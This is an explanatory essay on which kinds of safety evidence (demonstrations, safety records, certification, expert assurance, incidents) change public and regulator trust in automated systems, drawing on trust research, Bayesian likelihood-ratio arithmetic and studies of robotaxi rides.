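# Which Safety Evidence Changes Public and Regulator Trust in Automated Systems

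## Trust, trustworthiness and what evidence of safety can show

Automated systems drive cars, fly aircraft, run industrial plants and answer medical questions, and most of the people they could harm cannot inspect them. Those people rely on second-hand evidence, such as a video of a car handling a busy junction, a published crash rate, a certificate, a scientist's reassurance or news of an accident. Regulators see more of the engineering, but they too must judge a system before they have seen how it performs over its working life. For decades, researchers have studied how such evidence affects people, mostly in nuclear power, vaccines and industrial automation. They use several terms that sound alike but mean different things.

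### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, or on those responsible for it, when a failure by either could harm that person. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definition much later work on AI has borrowed, describes trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour that may or may not follow from it. A pilot can trust an autopilot and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

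Trustworthiness is whether a system or institution deserves to be relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes it as a property of the thing trusted, whereas trust is an attitude of the person trusting, and either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who trusts an AI model because its interface looks polished. Rich developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so a polished interface is weak evidence of a good model. But if someone degraded the model and left the interface alone, this user would trust the model just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted even when the model happens to be good. They define trust as warranted only if a change in the model's actual trustworthiness could change the user's trust.

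Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Lee and See give examples of trust that was too high and too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A less visible error is trust that doesn't vary with a system's reliability in different conditions, which Lee and See describe as a lack of specificity. A passenger who trusts a robotaxi (a driverless car that carries paying passengers) equally on a dry afternoon and in a snowstorm may trust it the right amount on average, but too little on the dry afternoon and too much in the snowstorm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points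 out that better calibration improves how people use a machine without making the machine more reliable.

Acceptance is willingness to use a system or permit its use, and it can rise or fall separately from trust. Someone who distrusts robotaxis may still ride one home because the buses have stopped. A parent may believe everything the health authority says about a vaccine and still decline it because they think their child is unlikely to be exposed to the disease. Ridership and vaccination rates therefore measure acceptance, and a researcher who treats them as measures of trust will sometimes conclude that trust rose when it fell, or fell when it rose.

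### Trust in machines and trust in institutions

Many philosophers would say that people rely on machines but do not trust them. If an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner may be disappointed, but she has not been betrayed. On this view, a passenger relies on the car and trusts only the company that runs it. Research on automation uses "trust" for both, which is harmless as long as the writer states who trusts whom to do what. For example, a passenger may trust the car to keep its lane, doubt that the company would disclose a crash, and expect the regulator to act if it found out. For AI, Jacovi and colleagues likewise want the "contract" stated, meaning the particular thing a model is trusted to uphold, such as accuracy or equal treatment.

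The distinction between trust in a system and trust in the people responsible for it matters because the same news can affect each differently. If a company promptly reports a fault it found itself, a reader has reason to think less of the product and perhaps more of the company.

Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a triangle of a person, a hazard and experts. The person forms a perception of the hazard's risk, while the experts formally assess the risk and tell her the result. How far their assessment changes her perception depends on how much she trusts them. She trusts them more for their role than as individuals. People trust an engineer they have never met because engineers in general are trained and regulated.

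Surveys have linked trust in such roles to many qualities (Eiser and White count sixteen), including expertise, fairness, sympathy and predictability. Factor analyses, which group questions that people tend to answer alike, reduce the list to two or three. The usual three are competence (do they know what they are doing?), care (do they mind what happens to people like me?) and honesty (would they tell me if something were wrong?). Management researchers arrived at the closely similar categories of ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapt these for machines as performance (what the automation does), purpose (why its designers built it) and process (how it works). The match is weakest for honesty, because an algorithm cannot be candid, and the closest equivalent is that users can understand how it operates.

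Most technical safety evidence addresses only competence. A low crash rate does not show whether the company would publish a high one, so a developer who responds to doubts about its honesty with more performance data has not addressed them.

Eiser and White also distinguish baseline trust, the general level a person starts from, from marginal trust, the change caused by one new piece of information. Someone who generally believes weather forecasters has high baseline trust, and marginal trust is how much that belief changes after yesterday's forecast proves wrong. Polls that rank institutions measure baseline trust. Finding out which evidence changes trust requires studying marginal trust, on which there was much less research when Eiser and White wrote.

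### Five kinds of evidence

A demonstration lets people watch or use the system, usually under conditions the developer has chosen. A safety record counts harmful outcomes over a stated amount of real use and compares the count with a benchmark. Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that a system meets a stated standard. Expert assurance is experts' stated judgement that a system is safe, without a formal check against a standard. An incident is an accident, near miss or discovered failure that becomes known outside the organisation responsible. A developer can combine all of these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

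Jacovi and colleagues observe that data from real use reflect the conditions that matter, but nobody can arrange for rare and dangerous situations to appear in them. A purpose-built test can include those situations, but may then poorly reflect ordinary use. A layperson who relies on an expert's opinion must still decide whether the expert deserves trust.

### The likelihood ratio

How much should an observation change anyone's mind? The standard answer in probability theory is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe:

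likelihood ratio = P(observation, if unsafe) ÷ P(observation, if safe)

A ratio above 1 counts against the system and a ratio below 1 counts in its favour. At exactly 1 the observation is worthless, however striking it looks. The ratio combines with what a person believed beforehand through odds:

new odds that the system is unsafe = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new robotaxi is unsafe, meaning that its crash rate is above an agreed limit. Her odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then takes a faultless ride on a route that the developer has rehearsed. If 99 in 100 safe systems and 90 in 100 unsafe ones would manage that ride, it multiplies her odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91. Her odds fall to 0.227 and her probability to 18.5%. If she instead picks the route herself, in heavy rain, and 95 in 100 safe systems but only 30 in 100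 unsafe ones would get through, the ratio is 0.32 and a faultless ride lowers her probability to about 7%. By the same arithmetic, an incident that is ten times as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one raises her probability from 20% to 71%.

The weight of a passed test therefore depends on how often an unsafe system would also pass. Jacovi and colleagues' ideal evaluation, which a system can pass only if it is capable of what its users expect, has a ratio of zero. Ratios from separate observations can be multiplied if each observation adds new information. A second ride on the rehearsed route adds almost none, because a car that completed it once would very probably complete it again.

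Two people can apply the rule correctly to the same evidence and still disagree because they started from different odds. The public may therefore disagree with experts without having misread the evidence. Extreme starting beliefs can also make later evidence useless. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many further successes an assessor needs after one failure to regain 95% confidence. The number is finite for most of the starting beliefs it considers, but for one of them a single failure reduces her confidence to zero and no number of successes can restore it.

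### The zero-failure bound

Developers often report that nothing has gone wrong so far. What such a report is worth follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in any one trial. It then succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent trials running with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set its probability at 5%:

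(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that any system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* trials.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
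|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which included a major vascular injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, that record was compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or as high as 12 in 100. A recent example from AI testing uses the top row of the table. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, recorded no false admissions among 20 components in a control condition. It reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate, against a tolerance of 20%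 fixed in advance, and limited the claim to the kinds of component sampled.

The bound is a worst case and should not be used as an estimate. A small trial gives a high limit even if the procedure is perfectly safe. Drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can overstate how common the effect is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more generally that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends combining the event-free result with whatever else is known.

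The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. A system that practically never fails would almost certainly do this, while one that fails once in 100 trials would do so with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. The run therefore cuts the odds that the system is the less reliable of the two about twentyfold. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials would produce the same run with probability 0.97, so the run is hardly evidence against that failure rate. If one failure in 10,000 is already unacceptable, as it would be for fatal crashes per journey, 300 clean journeys should barely change a sceptic's mind.

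This reasoning assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Trials are not independent when the same cause could make many of them fail. If a car drives one street a thousand times in an afternoon, or a chatbot answers a thousand rewordings of one question, the evidence is closer to one trial than to a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows what an assessor can still claim when she cannot rule out correlation between trials.

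Trials must be representative, meaning drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system, and the failure rate must stay constant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) models road tests of self-driving cars with a constant chance of failure per mile, but assumes a new rate after a major software update or a move to another country. Miles driven before the change then count as evidence only with a further argument. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the assessor must quantify her confidence that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old. The paper's example is the change from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. For AI models, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires enough trials, realistic inputs, and also some reason to think that a pass reflects safety rather than the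 model having learned to pass the test.

Treating a count of zero failures as evidence of safety also means assuming that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them that when researchers report no harms, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients, and for how long.

### What studies of trust can show

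The two standards describe how much people's trust should change in response to evidence. Researchers have studied how much it actually changes, but their study designs vary widely in strength.

The cheapest way to study trust is to ask people to rate imagined events. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues gave participants 45 short statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, such as that its record-keeping was good or that it was poor, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. This method covers many events quickly and lets researchers compare the same person's ratings of different events. But it records how people expect to feel about events that put them at no risk. If the bad events on the list are more serious than the good ones, comparing average ratings also can't separate the effect of an event being bad from the effect of it being more serious.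 Participants may also answer carelessly. In *Investigating drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles' decisions of lane changing events*, Ayoub and Zhou paid 250 online participants two dollars each to judge 20 lane-change scenarios, each shown once as a table and once as a picture. They discarded the fastest responses, but still listed as a limitation that they could not tell how seriously people had taken the task.

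Randomised message experiments randomly assign people to read different texts, such as a crash statistic with or without its margin of error. Because assignment is random, a difference in average trust larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. This design isolates the effect of wording better than any other. But participants read closely what they might have skipped at home, they see no competing messages, and researchers often measure the effect within minutes.

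Before-and-after measurements suit experiences that a text cannot convey, such as a first ride in a driverless car. Asking the same person twice measures marginal trust directly. The researcher also needs a second group that answers both questionnaires but skips the ride. Otherwise, the researcher cannot tell whether trust changed because of the ride, a news story in between, or answering the same questions again. People who volunteer for the ride may also differ from those who would refuse it.

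Representative surveys are the best source on a population's baseline trust, but they are poor evidence of what causes it. If people who think a company is honest also trust it, its perceived honesty may have produced the trust, or they may think it honest because they already liked its product. Eiser and White add that respondents do not always answer the question they were asked. For example, someone asked how far she trusts her friends on the risks of mobile phones may simply report that she trusts her friends in general.

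Comparisons of people's views before and after a real event have the realism that the other designs lack, but they depend on luck. Eiser and two colleagues had mailed out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, and they wrote to the same people again afterwards. Researchers cannot assign accidents at random, and after one as famous as Chernobyl there is no comparison group that has not heard of it. Where exposure varies by distance or date, they can compare the change among people close to the event with the change among those further away, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

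All these designs also depend on how the researcher measures trust. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, criticises studies that treat how often people follow a machine's advice as a measure of trust, when it measures reliance. Questionnaires address trust as an attitude, but AI researchers have mostly borrowed theirs from other fields and reworded them without checking that they still measure the same thing. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task, with nothing at stake, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

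A rise in trust also doesn't show that the trust is deserved. To test whether it is, Jacovi and colleagues propose a different experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system itself better or worse, and then measure trust again. How closely trust tracks the change in the system indicates how much of it was warranted.

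## Why bad news moves trust more than good news

People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Paul Slovic tested a version of this belief with 45 statements about the running of a nuclear plant. His asymmetry principle holds that bad news about how people manage a hazard lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it. Later studies found that the principle holds in some conditions and reverses in others. Some of the asymmetry is also sound reasoning. If the principle always held at full strength, developers would gain little from publishing evidence of safety, because one failure could undo the trust built over years.

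### Slovic's 45 news items

In April 1992, Slovic and his colleagues asked 103 students to imagine that the plant was in their own community. The students rated each item's impact on their trust in the managers from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). They judged each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived dataset, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

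Slovic's results, published in 1993, were lopsided. Half the students (50.0%) gave a 6 or 7 to a report that people living near the plant were in worse health than average. Only 18.3% rated a report that the neighbours were in better health as highly. The strongest good news, which 38.4% rated 6 or 7, was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down. Public tours, a government inspector on site and regular public hearings all had weaker effects. In the ranking of average effects that Eiser and White print, five years without problems is about halfway down the good news and a single year is near the bottom. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job are at the top of the bad news.

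Slovic counted only the most extreme ratings, so his figures could have exaggerated the gap. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, instead averaged all the answers in his data, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news still had about one and a half times the effect of good news, with a mean of −4.73 against 3.07. But those averages compare unlike events, such as falsified records and donations to local charities, so matched pairs such as the two health reports are better evidence. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, also found results consistent with the asymmetry outside nuclear power, in a survey of 393 student nurses about risks at work.

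### Why bad news might count for more

Slovic offered four reasons why bad news affects trust more than good news. Bad news is easier to see, because it usually comes as a definite incident such as an accident or a lie, whereas nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. Bad news also carries more weight once people notice it. People believe sources of bad news more readily than sources of good news. Distrust also sustains itself, because people who distrust a plant avoid the contact with it that might change their minds, and they interpret later events according to what they already think.

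Slovic's questionnaire mainly measures how much weight people give each piece of news. Every student read every item, so no item was more visible than another. Slovic presented all the items as things that had happened, so the students had no reason to ask whether the source was honest.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, tested credibility directly in three studies. They told people about scientific research on possible health dangers and varied the findings. People had more confidence in results that indicated a risk than in those that indicated little or none, and their confidence grew as the indicated risk grew. They believed the same animal tests more when the results showed a food additive to be harmful than when they showed it to be harmless. The credibility of the source did not affect this preference.

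Trusting findings of harm more than findings of no harm can be reasonable, because a finding of harm is a definite result, whereas a study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) therefore separated whether a message about a food additive was reassuring from whether it reported a definite or a null result. Their 235 participants still trusted messages of risk more, but only those who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring messages.

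### Single events and standing policies

White and Eiser noticed that Slovic's list mixed two kinds of news. Some items described a single event, such as an accident at a plant in another state. Others described a policy that would govern many events, such as the careful selection and training of employees. When they sorted the items this way, they found that bad news moved trust more than good news mainly when the items described single events. They then wrote new items that separated events from policies more clearly, and the difference between the two kinds was even sharper among new participants.

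| Items about nuclear plants | Bad news | Good news | Bad ÷ good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, single events (scale to 7) | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's items, policies (scale to 7) | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items, single events (scale to 3) | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items, policies (scale to 3) | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

*The figures are the average size of the change in trust, whatever its direction.*

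In both studies, a bad event moved trust about twice as far as a good one. A good policy moved trust nearly as far as a bad policy in Slovic's data, and just as far with the new items. White and Eiser explain this by arguing that a policy is more diagnostic than an event, meaning it reveals more about what kind of organisation is running the plant. One successful day could result from good management or luck, whereas a training programme affects what employees do every day.

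Eiser and White conclude that an organisation wanting to build trust should tell people about its good policies instead of its particular successes. This advice assumes that people believe the policy exists and that staff follow it. Respondents to the questionnaire could take that for granted. In practice, a careless company can announce a training programme as easily as a careful one, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The local board in Slovic's list is different from most promises because its members could close the plant whether or not the managers kept their word (outside bodies with power over a developer come up again under certification).

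### What people already believe

Most of the early evidence for the asymmetry came from studies of nuclear power, which many people already disliked. For them, bad news about a nuclear plant was both negative and consistent with what they believed. The asymmetry could therefore come from a negativity bias, which gives extra weight to anything bad, or from a confirmatory bias, which gives extra weight to anything that fits existing beliefs.

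To separate them, White and Eiser gave participants the same kinds of news about the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Good policies now raised trust more than bad ones lowered it, but single bad events still had more effect than single good ones. The cause remains somewhat uncertain because the two industries differ in more than popularity. White and Eiser chose pharmaceuticals as a less dangerous hazard, and people may reasonably react less to mismanagement when the worst outcome is less severe.

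Comparing people who hold different attitudes to the same hazard avoids this problem. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, negative events affected trust more than positive ones, as Slovic would predict. When they divided respondents by attitude, most of the pattern looked like confirmatory bias, because people who were clearly for or against the technology read events in line with their existing position. But bad news still had more impact than good among people with intermediate attitudes, and confirmatory bias cannot easily explain this because they had no firm position to defend. Bad news may therefore outweigh good news by more for a new technology, about which many people are undecided, than for an old one.

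In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found the same influence of prior attitudes in two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. People who initially distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. Those with low trust in nuclear power considered bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people did. White, Pahl and colleagues ran a second experiment with 252 participants, using a vitamin instead of a less popular additive. This time, good news changed people's view of the risk more than bad news did. Surveys before and after the Chernobyl accident showed that prior attitudes also persist through real events.

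Prior attitudes therefore protect a trusted organisation from some bad news and keep a distrusted one from benefiting much from good news. Neither effect brings trust closer to how trustworthy the organisation is. A trusted company that has become careless can keep its reputation longer than it should.

### An accident and a quiet year

How much of the asymmetry would remain in someone who reasoned perfectly? Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a plant is badly run. A badly run plant has a 10% chance of an accident in any year, and a well-run plant has a 1% chance. An accident is therefore 10 times as likely at a badly run plant. If one happens, her odds that the plant is badly run rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53%.

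If the year passes quietly, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.909. Her odds fall only slightly and the probability drops to about 9.2%. The accident moves her by 43 percentage points and the quiet year by less than one. To return to where she started after an accident, she needs *n* quiet years such that

10 × 0.909ⁿ = 1

which gives *n* = ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 24.

| What she has observed | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the plant is badly run |
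|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| One quiet year | 0.909 | 9.2% |
| One accident | 10 | 53% |
| One accident, then 10 quiet years | 3.9 | 30% |
| One accident, then 24 quiet years | 1.02 | 10% |

This observer has no bias against the plant. A year without an accident barely changes her opinion because even badly run plants go without one in nine years out of ten. Her trust also doesn't tend to fall over time. Before the year begins, the overall chance of an accident is 1.9%, so she faces a small chance of a large loss of trust and a large chance of a small gain. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, her estimate of the probability that the plant is badly run averages exactly 10% after the year, the same as before it.

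The size of the asymmetry depends on how rare accidents are. Suppose instead that a badly run plant had an accident every other year on average and a well-run plant one year in 20. An accident would still multiply the odds that a plant is badly run by 10, but four quiet years would more than offset it, because a badly run plant would rarely go that long without an accident. Good news can also move trust more than bad news. Suppose a surprise inspection is so strict that half of all well-run plants fail it, along with 95% of badly run ones. A failure multiplies the odds that a plant is badly run by only 1.9, whereas a pass divides them by 10.

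Prior attitudes can also legitimately affect this calculation. The observer above assumed that she would hear about any accident. A more suspicious person may think that the managers of a badly run plant would hide nine accidents in ten, while those of a well-run plant would report them all. For him, the probability that a badly run plant reports a quiet year is 0.90 (no accident) plus 0.09 (a hidden accident), or 0.99, the same as for a well-run plant. The likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of reported quiet years will reassure him. He may be wrong about the managers, but given what he believes, he is right to ignore their reports. To change his mind, they would have to give him a way to learn of accidents that does not depend on them.

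### Telling sound inference from bias

An asymmetry in people's ratings is therefore not enough to show that they are biased. Slovic's study could not settle whether they are, because nobody knows how often well-run and badly run plants would produce each of his 45 items. Experiments with computers can test this better because the researcher sets how often the system fails.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people learned more from an AI's errors than from its successes when it overstated its confidence, but the reverse when it understated it, so they were not simply reacting more to anything bad. The 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a question about moving dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They were then told immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group, but it was overconfident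 in one group and underconfident in another. Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a learning rate describes how far each outcome shifts a person's general trust in the AI. With the overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a correct answer. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a correct answer. The rates were closer to equal when the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

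In both groups where the system's confidence was distorted, people learned most from the outcomes that exposed the distortion. These were wrong answers given with high confidence when the system was overconfident, and right answers given with low confidence when it was underconfident. The task was easy to learn from because participants got instant feedback and a bonus of one cent per correct judgement, neither of which is available to people who read about one accident a year.

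Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured an asymmetry in the direction Slovic described. They asked 75 people to pick out images they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, participants made a choice, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid on a scale converted to 0–100. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on how the person had answered, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

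Failures could have moved trust more than successes in this experiment without any negativity bias, because a person who merely kept a running average of the aid's performance would show a similar pattern. If her estimate is 80%, a failure is 80 points away from it and a success is 20 points away, so a failure should move the average four times as far. At 70% the ratio would be 2.3, and at 90% it would be 9. In comparisons where only the aid's advice differed, the actual ratios were about 2.6 and 3.1. The comparison is rough because trust ratings are not probability estimates. By the last round, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability, in the right order but somewhat below the true figures.

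The same data contain clearer signs that people adjusted their trust wrongly. When the aid gave wrong advice to people whose first choice had been right, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended with the wrong answer but by 3.7 points if they ended with the right one, although the aid had failed equally in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people judged the advice partly by a result that also depended on their own choice. A running average should also produce a different ratio for each level of reliability, but the level made no significant difference to the adjustments. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's own first choice had been wrong, which Yang and colleagues count as another bias. That adjustment is easier to defend, since an aid that succeeds where its user failed may have solved a harder problem.

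Outcome bias leads people to forgive a near miss and punish an accident, even when the near miss reveals just as much about the system. They therefore trust a system too much if it has been lucky and too little if it has not.

Bad news is also more visible than good news, as Slovic pointed out, and this causes another error even among people who weigh each item of news correctly. Newspapers report accidents but seldom report quiet years. A reader who updates only on what she reads will apply the factor of 10 after the accident but not the 24 small corrections that follow it, so her trust will stay too low. A developer can correct this by publishing how much the system has been used without harm, provided the reader has reason to believe the count.

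### How long the damage lasts

The geographer Roger Kasperson cited the asymmetry principle in written testimony to the United States Congress on nuclear waste (Kasperson (2011), in *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste*). He argued that the government would find it hard to regain public trust because people thought of nuclear waste in largely negative terms and because events that erode trust have more effect than events that strengthen it. He recommended planning on the assumption that distrust would continue, and moving waste management from the Department of Energy to a public corporation. However, the students in Slovic's study rated each item in isolation, so his data don't measure how trust changes over years.

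*Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) examines how public trust changed in Britain during a series of alarming stories about genetically modified crops. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. In 1999 a laboratory study suggested that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch butterflies, and in 2000 news emerged that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed. The share of survey respondents with confidence in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology fell from 40.19% in 1996 to 34.39% in 1999, then rose to 50.30% by 2002. Confidence fell by about six points in three years and rose by about sixteen in the next three, so it recovered faster than it had fallen.

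The figures do not refute the principle, because nobody measured how much good and bad news people received in each period. Press coverage peaked in 1999 and then became more positive, field studies did not confirm the finding about butterflies, and no harm to health emerged. The starting figure may also have already been low, because in March 1996 the government had admitted a possible link between "mad cow" disease and a fatal human illness after years of denying any risk. James and Marks attribute the rebound to prior attitudes combined with knowledge of science. Whatever the cause, national trust recovered within three years, although the principle might suggest that such events would depress it for much longer.

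People may also keep using a system they trust less. In the robot experiment in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot completed a delivery, then fell to 57.0 after it failed at one. The fall was larger than the rise, but the success always came first, so the fall began from a higher point. Yet 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, and 63% were after two.

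### The mistake that raised trust

Eiser and White argue that people distinguish between the kinds of failure this section has so far grouped together as "bad news". They borrow a scheme from signal detection theory. When a plant is in danger, its manager can respond (a hit) or overlook the danger (a miss). When there is no danger, he can correctly carry on (an all clear) or raise the alarm for nothing (a false alarm). Eiser and White added whether he was open with the public about what had happened, which makes eight possible events.

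The researchers expected trust to depend on whether the decision was correct, whether it leaned towards caution, and whether the manager was open about it. These resemble competence, care and honesty. Participants read about all eight events at a nuclear plant and rated how each would change their trust in the management.

Openness and caution both raised trust, as expected. Trust rose by an average of 0.22 when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It rose by 0.37 after hits and false alarms, the two cautious responses, and fell after misses and all clears. Whether the decision was correct made little difference. Trust fell by an average of 0.19 after correct decisions and 0.39 after incorrect ones, a difference that chance could explain.

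In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) found that being open about a false alarm raised trust in managers more than responding openly to a real danger did. They call this the False Alarm Effect. In the example that participants read, managers shut down the plant and warned local residents because of a faulty warning system. Even a false alarm that managers kept from the public did not lower trust. Trust fell most when managers concealed a miss. It fell much less when they admitted one, even in a serious example where they had ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which then released toxic material.

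The accident arithmetic helps to explain why concealment damages trust so much. Take again the suspicious observer who believes that a badly run plant hides nine accidents in ten and a well-run plant hides none. The probability of an accident that managers then announce is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01, at a badly run plant and also 0.01 at a well-run one, so an announcement leaves his opinion unchanged. If a journalist uncovers a hidden accident, the observer can be certain that the plant is badly run, because he assumes that well-run plants hide nothing. Few people hold beliefs this tidy, and managers did lose some trust when they admitted a miss, but a hidden accident still damages trust more once it is uncovered.

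Bad news also reduces trust in people other than the one responsible. In a later experiment, when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. An organisation can therefore lose trust because of a competitor's mistake.

There is weaker evidence for the False Alarm Effect, in which an error raises trust when it is both cautious and open, than for the importance of caution and openness. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Correctness, caution and openness all mattered, and together they explained an average of 43% of the variation in trust. The False Alarm Effect requires an interaction between these factors, in which the effect of one depends on another, but the interactions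 found were weak and contradictory.

Eiser and White's participants also judged one event at a time. One unnecessary evacuation may make managers seem careful, but a tenth false alarm would suggest that they cannot tell a fire from a faulty sensor. Eiser and White cite the story of the boy who cried wolf but do not say how many false alarms people would forgive.

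## Live demonstrations and first-hand experience

Most studies of first rides in driverless cars find that passengers trust the cars more afterwards. Passengers can feel the car brake and watch it respond to a cyclist, so they rely less on other people's accounts. They learn a lot about comfort from a ride but almost nothing about the risk of a fatal crash, so whether the added trust is justified depends on what they trust the car to do.

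First-hand experiences differ mainly in who sets the conditions. In a staged demonstration, the developer picks the route, the time and often the audience. When people book an ordinary robotaxi ride, for example, they choose where and when to go within the company's service area. With repeated ordinary use, they also encounter roadworks, rainstorms and rush hours that nobody chose.

### Staged rides

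At a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida, attendees rode twice along a set path of about 200 metres in a car that a University of South Florida laboratory had built. In *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report what 166 of them thought of the technology's safety before and after the rides. The number who agreed or strongly agreed that it was safe rose from 72 (43%) to 131 (79%). These people were already interested enough in automated vehicles to attend the conference.

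Figures from pilot projects are even higher. After one in Arlington, Texas, cited by Shi and colleagues, 99% of riders said they had felt safe. But almost anyone will feel safe on a slow shuttle that completes its route, and even a shuttle with a rare but dangerous fault will complete nearly every trip. Promoters of free rides can be open about their purpose. *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point*, an article from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, states, "The free ride is not the product. Trust is."

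Riders may also not know how much of the driving a person did. In 2019 and 2020, a free automated shuttle ran in Providence, Rhode Island, with an attendant aboard who could take the controls. Researchers at Brown University surveyed people on and near it, and The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?* reports that 77% expected riding in an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as driving themselves. But some riders were unsure how often the attendant had to drive, so they could not tell whether a good trip was due to the shuttle or the attendant. The Policy Lab recommends that governments require operators to publish how often, and in what conditions, their vehicles need human help.

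### First rides in Guangzhou

The best-known measurement of trust after a first driverless car ride comes from Guangzhou, China. In late 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people who had never been in an automated vehicle on a 15-kilometre trip through city traffic in a commercial robotaxi (*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*). The trip lasted about 40 minutes and avoided the rush hours. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.13).

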